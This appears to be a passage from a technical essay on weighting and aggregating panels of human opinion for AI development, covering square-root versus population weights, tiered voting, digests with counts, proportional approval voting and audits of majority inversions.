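Suppose everyone in a group of n people chooses by coin toss, and n is odd. One person decides the verdict only if the others split evenly, which happens with probability close to

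√(2 / (πn))

If everyone else votes at random between two options, one person's vote decides a group's majority verdict about 8% of the time in a group of 101 and 0.8% of the time in a group of 10,001. A person in the larger group is a tenth as likely to decide the verdict, so for everyone to have equal influence, the larger group's verdict must be ten times as likely to decide the overall result. A group's chance of being decisive should therefore grow with the square root of its population. Under Penrose's square-root rule, a group with a hundred times as many people gets ten times the weight.

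A group's weight only approximates its chance of being decisive, and the approximation is poor when there are few groups. In the earlier example, the regions have 1,000,000, 1,000,000 and 40,000 people. Their square-root weights are 1,000, 1,000 and 200, so any two regions can outvote the third. The same is true with equal weights and with population weights, so all three schemes always choose the same winner. With three panels, reweighting the verdicts can change the outcome only if one panel gets at least half of the total weight.

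The square-root rule also depends on the assumption that people vote independently. Suppose instead that each group has its own leaning, so that its underlying support for A varies around 50% with a standard deviation of s. The typical size of the margin, in votes, is then roughly

√(n + 4s²n²)

The first term comes from individual coin tosses and the second from the shared leaning. If s is one percentage point, the second term is larger in any group of more than 2,500 people.

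| People in the group | Typical margin, no shared leaning | Typical margin, s = 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 224 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20,025 |

Between the last two rows, the population grows 100-fold. The typical margin grows tenfold without a shared leaning and about 90-fold with one.

The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson showed in 2006 that a group's verdict should ideally count in proportion to how much its members can be expected to gain, on balance, from getting their way. If everyone cares equally, the weight should be proportional to the expected margin. When people vote in blocks of like-minded neighbours and the blocks are the same size everywhere, a larger country has more blocks, their differences partly cancel out, and the square-root rule still holds. But if every country has the same number of blocks, a country's expected margin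 grows in proportion to its population, and so should its weight.

Sascha Kurz, Nicola Maaser and Stefan Napel reached a similar conclusion in 2017 for decisions with a range of possible positions, such as how strict a rule should be. Square-root weights gave everyone equal influence when people's opinions were independent, but with even modest differences between groups, equal influence required weights nearly proportional to population.

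AI developers often form panels by region or language because they expect opinions to differ across these groups. For these panels, population weights are a better default than square-root weights. If the panels send tallies, the developer should weight their vote shares by population rather than their verdicts. A developer can also give extra weight to groups that a model serves badly, as APPA does, but that is a different aim from counting people equally.

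Weighting makes an estimate less precise. If each of the three regions above has a panel of 100, population weights leave the small region's panel with almost no influence. The estimate from all 300 participants is then about as precise as one from 208 people drawn at random from the whole population. With support of 51%, 51% and 10%, the weighted result for A is 50.2%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. The developer should report that this result doesn't show which option the majority prefers.

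### Choosing the groups and removing tiers

If a developer reshuffled the 300 people from the three-panel example into random panels, B would almost certainly win. A would have about 37 votes in each panel, give or take four, and its chance of winning two of them would be less than one in a billion. Random panels don't help when the overall vote is nearly tied, but then any majority they overrule is narrow.

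Members of random panels may not share a language or local knowledge, and minorities can disappear from the verdicts. An opinion held by 20% of people would probably lose in every large random panel, so the reports would look unanimous. If like-minded people were grouped together, the same minority could win at least one panel. The conflict between random and like-minded grouping mostly disappears if panels send tallies instead of verdicts, because grouping doesn't affect a two-option count. An organiser can then put similar people together to talk.

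Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that, if equal groups vote by plurality, a computer can quickly find a division that elects the option that would win a direct plurality vote. There may be no division that elects the option with the highest welfare, and finding the best division is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. An organiser needs everyone's votes to design the groups this way, and could count them directly instead. Someone who draws the groups after seeing the votes could also look for a division that favours another option. Setting the groups in advance, using a published rule or a random draw, is safer.

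Removing a tier is often simpler than redesigning it. If local panels report to national coordinators, who report to a company, the coordinators can add up the local tallies, explain local concerns and pass everything on without declaring a national winner. They lose some power, and the company has more to read, but accuracy can improve noticeably. In the earlier comparison, a direct vote of 27 people was right 70% of the time and a three-tier vote 66%. If each group can send only one option, lotteries can limit the worst-case loss, but they may sometimes choose an option that very few people want.

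### Digests with counts and links

A digest can keep the margins if it gives a count beside every claim. This is easy for votes, where "members preferred A" becomes "members preferred A by 51 to 49". For free-form comments, someone first has to label each comment as supporting, opposing or not mentioning the claim. The writer could then report that, out of 1,000 people, 400 wanted more buses, 30 wanted fewer and 570 didn't mention buses.

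Labelling errors affect rare views the most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comments raise a concern, and a language model correctly labels 95% of the comments that raise it and 95% of those that don't. It finds 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 others by mistake, so the digest reports that 68 people raised the concern instead of 20. A person could remove most of this error by checking the 68 flagged comments, which would take little time.

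Another design skips the labelling and asks the model to count the opinions itself before it writes, but this has had mixed results. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested it on 900 sets of political tweets and 900 sets of product reviews. One of the paper's measures compares the mix of opinions in the summary with the mix in the source, and lower scores are better. Adding the counting instruction to a basic prompt improved GPT-4o-mini's score from 30.8 to 27.3 but worsened that of Llama 3 8B, a small model, from 28.0 to 33.9. The instruction generally worked better when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

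Counting with a separate program is more dependable, because the writing model can't change the result. The belief-merging method that Aghaebe and colleagues tested already separates counting from writing, but it reduces the critics' views of each aspect of a film to a single judgement. That judgement is positive or negative unless the two sides are exactly balanced. In their data, critics openly contradicted each other on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films. Passing the counts to the writing model instead would keep that disagreement visible.

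Linking each claim in a digest to the comments behind it lets readers catch invented or distorted claims, but not omissions, because an omitted view has no claim to link from. To catch omissions, the organiser also needs to link every comment to the claims that cover it and publish a list of the comments that no claim covers. If 50 comments on that list share a concern, the digest needs a claim that covers it.

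### Selecting statements in proportion

When a digest has only a few places, the largest group can fill all of them. Suppose 100 people mark the statements they approve, and the digest has room for three. Sixty people approve statements A1, A2 and A3, and the other 40 approve B1, B2 and B3. If the three statements with the most approvals win, the digest contains only the A statements.

Proportional approval voting gives people less credit for each additional statement they approve. A person who approves j of the selected statements adds

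1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j

to the selection's score, and the selection with the highest total wins.

| Selection | Score from the 60 | Score from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three A statements | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Two A, one B | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| One A, two B | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Three B statements | 0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

Two A statements and one B statement win, because the third A statement would add only 60 × 1/3 = 20 points, while the first B statement adds 40. If the smaller group had only 20 of the 100 people, all three places would go to A statements. In general, with k places, if at least 1/k of the people approve the same statement, the rule guarantees that at least one of them approves a selected statement, and larger groups get stronger guarantees.

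This rule conflicts with the advice to send only totals. Suppose one panel has two members, one approving only a and the other only b. In another panel, one member approves both and the other neither. Both panels report one approval for a and one for b, but a selection containing both statements scores 2 in the first panel and 1.5 in the second. Karia and Lang prove that a group must report enough information to determine the difference in score between any two selections. There are more than two million ways to choose five statements from 50, so in practice the panels would have to share individual approvals and accept the privacy risk.

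Proportional selection works better for describing opinion than for writing rules. Under A1, a model should state moral objections, and under B1, it should stay neutral. A digest of opinion should contain both, but a constitution with both would contradict itself. Conitzer and colleagues suggest having a chatbot answer a contested question by listing several selected answers as bullet points, a use in which contradictions do no harm.

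Nobody can vote on every sentence a model might write, so the process also needs a way to produce candidate statements. Sara Fish and others proposed one in 2023, called generative social choice. A language model writes the statements and predicts how strongly each participant would agree with them, based on what that person has written. To choose five statements, the procedure looks for one that a fifth of the people would strongly support, assigns those people to it, and repeats the search among the rest. In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented by the five statements. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if the model predicts people's views accurately, so an organiser should ask some participants directly.

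### Auditing the results

An audit can show how often a tiered procedure overrules the majority. The organiser picks some questions at random, collects every individual vote on them, and works out the result under both a direct vote and the tiered procedure. The organiser should then report the share of questions where the two results differ and the size of each overruled majority, since overruling 51% of people is less serious than overruling 63%.

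Suppose a developer checks 500 of 10,000 comparisons and finds ten inversions, a rate of 2%. The full dataset probably has between about 110 and 360 inversions. If the audit finds none, the full dataset could still have as many as 60.

Sampling a few people on every question works less well. If a panel favours A by 51% to 49%, a majority among 20 of its members is little better than a coin toss at identifying the panel's preference, so the audit would report inversions that never happened. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) gives bounds in which the number of votes needed to identify a winner grows with the inverse square of the margin. For two options, about 270 randomly chosen people are enough to detect a 55–45 lead with 95% confidence, but a 51–49 lead takes about 6,800. Instant-runoff voting may need larger samples because a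 mistake in an early round can carry over into later ones. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015) proves that, for this method, a sample that grows roughly with the cube of the number of options is large enough, though fewer votes may do.

Ordinary election audits look for counting errors. In the risk-limiting audits described by the advocacy group STAR Voting, officials recount a sample of ballots and enlarge it if the sample doesn't match the announced result. These audits can miss an inversion, because one can occur even if every group counts perfectly.

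An inversion audit also requires someone to keep the individual votes. Xia and Conitzer note in *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules* that discarding ballots after summarising them protects voters' privacy but makes the winner harder to verify later. An organiser could ask an independent body to hold the votes on the sampled questions and delete them after the audit.

Digests need a different check, because there may be no votes to recount. The organiser can show participants the final text and ask whether it includes their view and fairly describes how much support that view had. Asking about each claim separately is better, since people may approve a whole package even when most of them would prefer a different one. It is also better to report the minority's answers separately, because a high average can hide their dissatisfaction.

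People may also approve a digest out of politeness or because they read it quickly. To test for this, the organiser could show some participants a version with their own view removed, then give them the correct one. If 90% approve the real digest and 80% approve the altered one, the 90% approval is weak evidence that the digest is faithful.

### Matching remedies to losses

| Remedy | Lost margins | Unequal weights | Lossy wording | Main cost |
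|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send tallies | Restores them | Corrects them only if the organiser reweights the votes | No effect | Less privacy in small groups |
| Split each group's weight by votes | Restores them, apart from rounding | No effect | No effect | Possible changes in turnout |
| Weight groups by population | No effect on verdicts | Corrects them | No effect | Less precise results |
| Form random groups of equal size | Makes inversions rare unless the vote is close | Corrects them among participants | No effect | Less shared language and local knowledge |
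| Remove a tier | Avoids one loss | Removes that tier's weights | Avoids one rewriting | More work for the next tier |
| Put counts and links in digests | Restores them if the labels are accurate | Lets readers see who took part, if counts are given by group | Exposes distortions and omissions | Labelling and checking |
| Select statements proportionally | No effect unless the digest adds counts | No effect | Protects sizeable minorities from omission | Needs individual approvals |
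| Audit and ask participants | Measures the harm | Measures the harm if the direct count uses population weights | Finds missing or misdescribed views | Someone must keep votes and contact people again |
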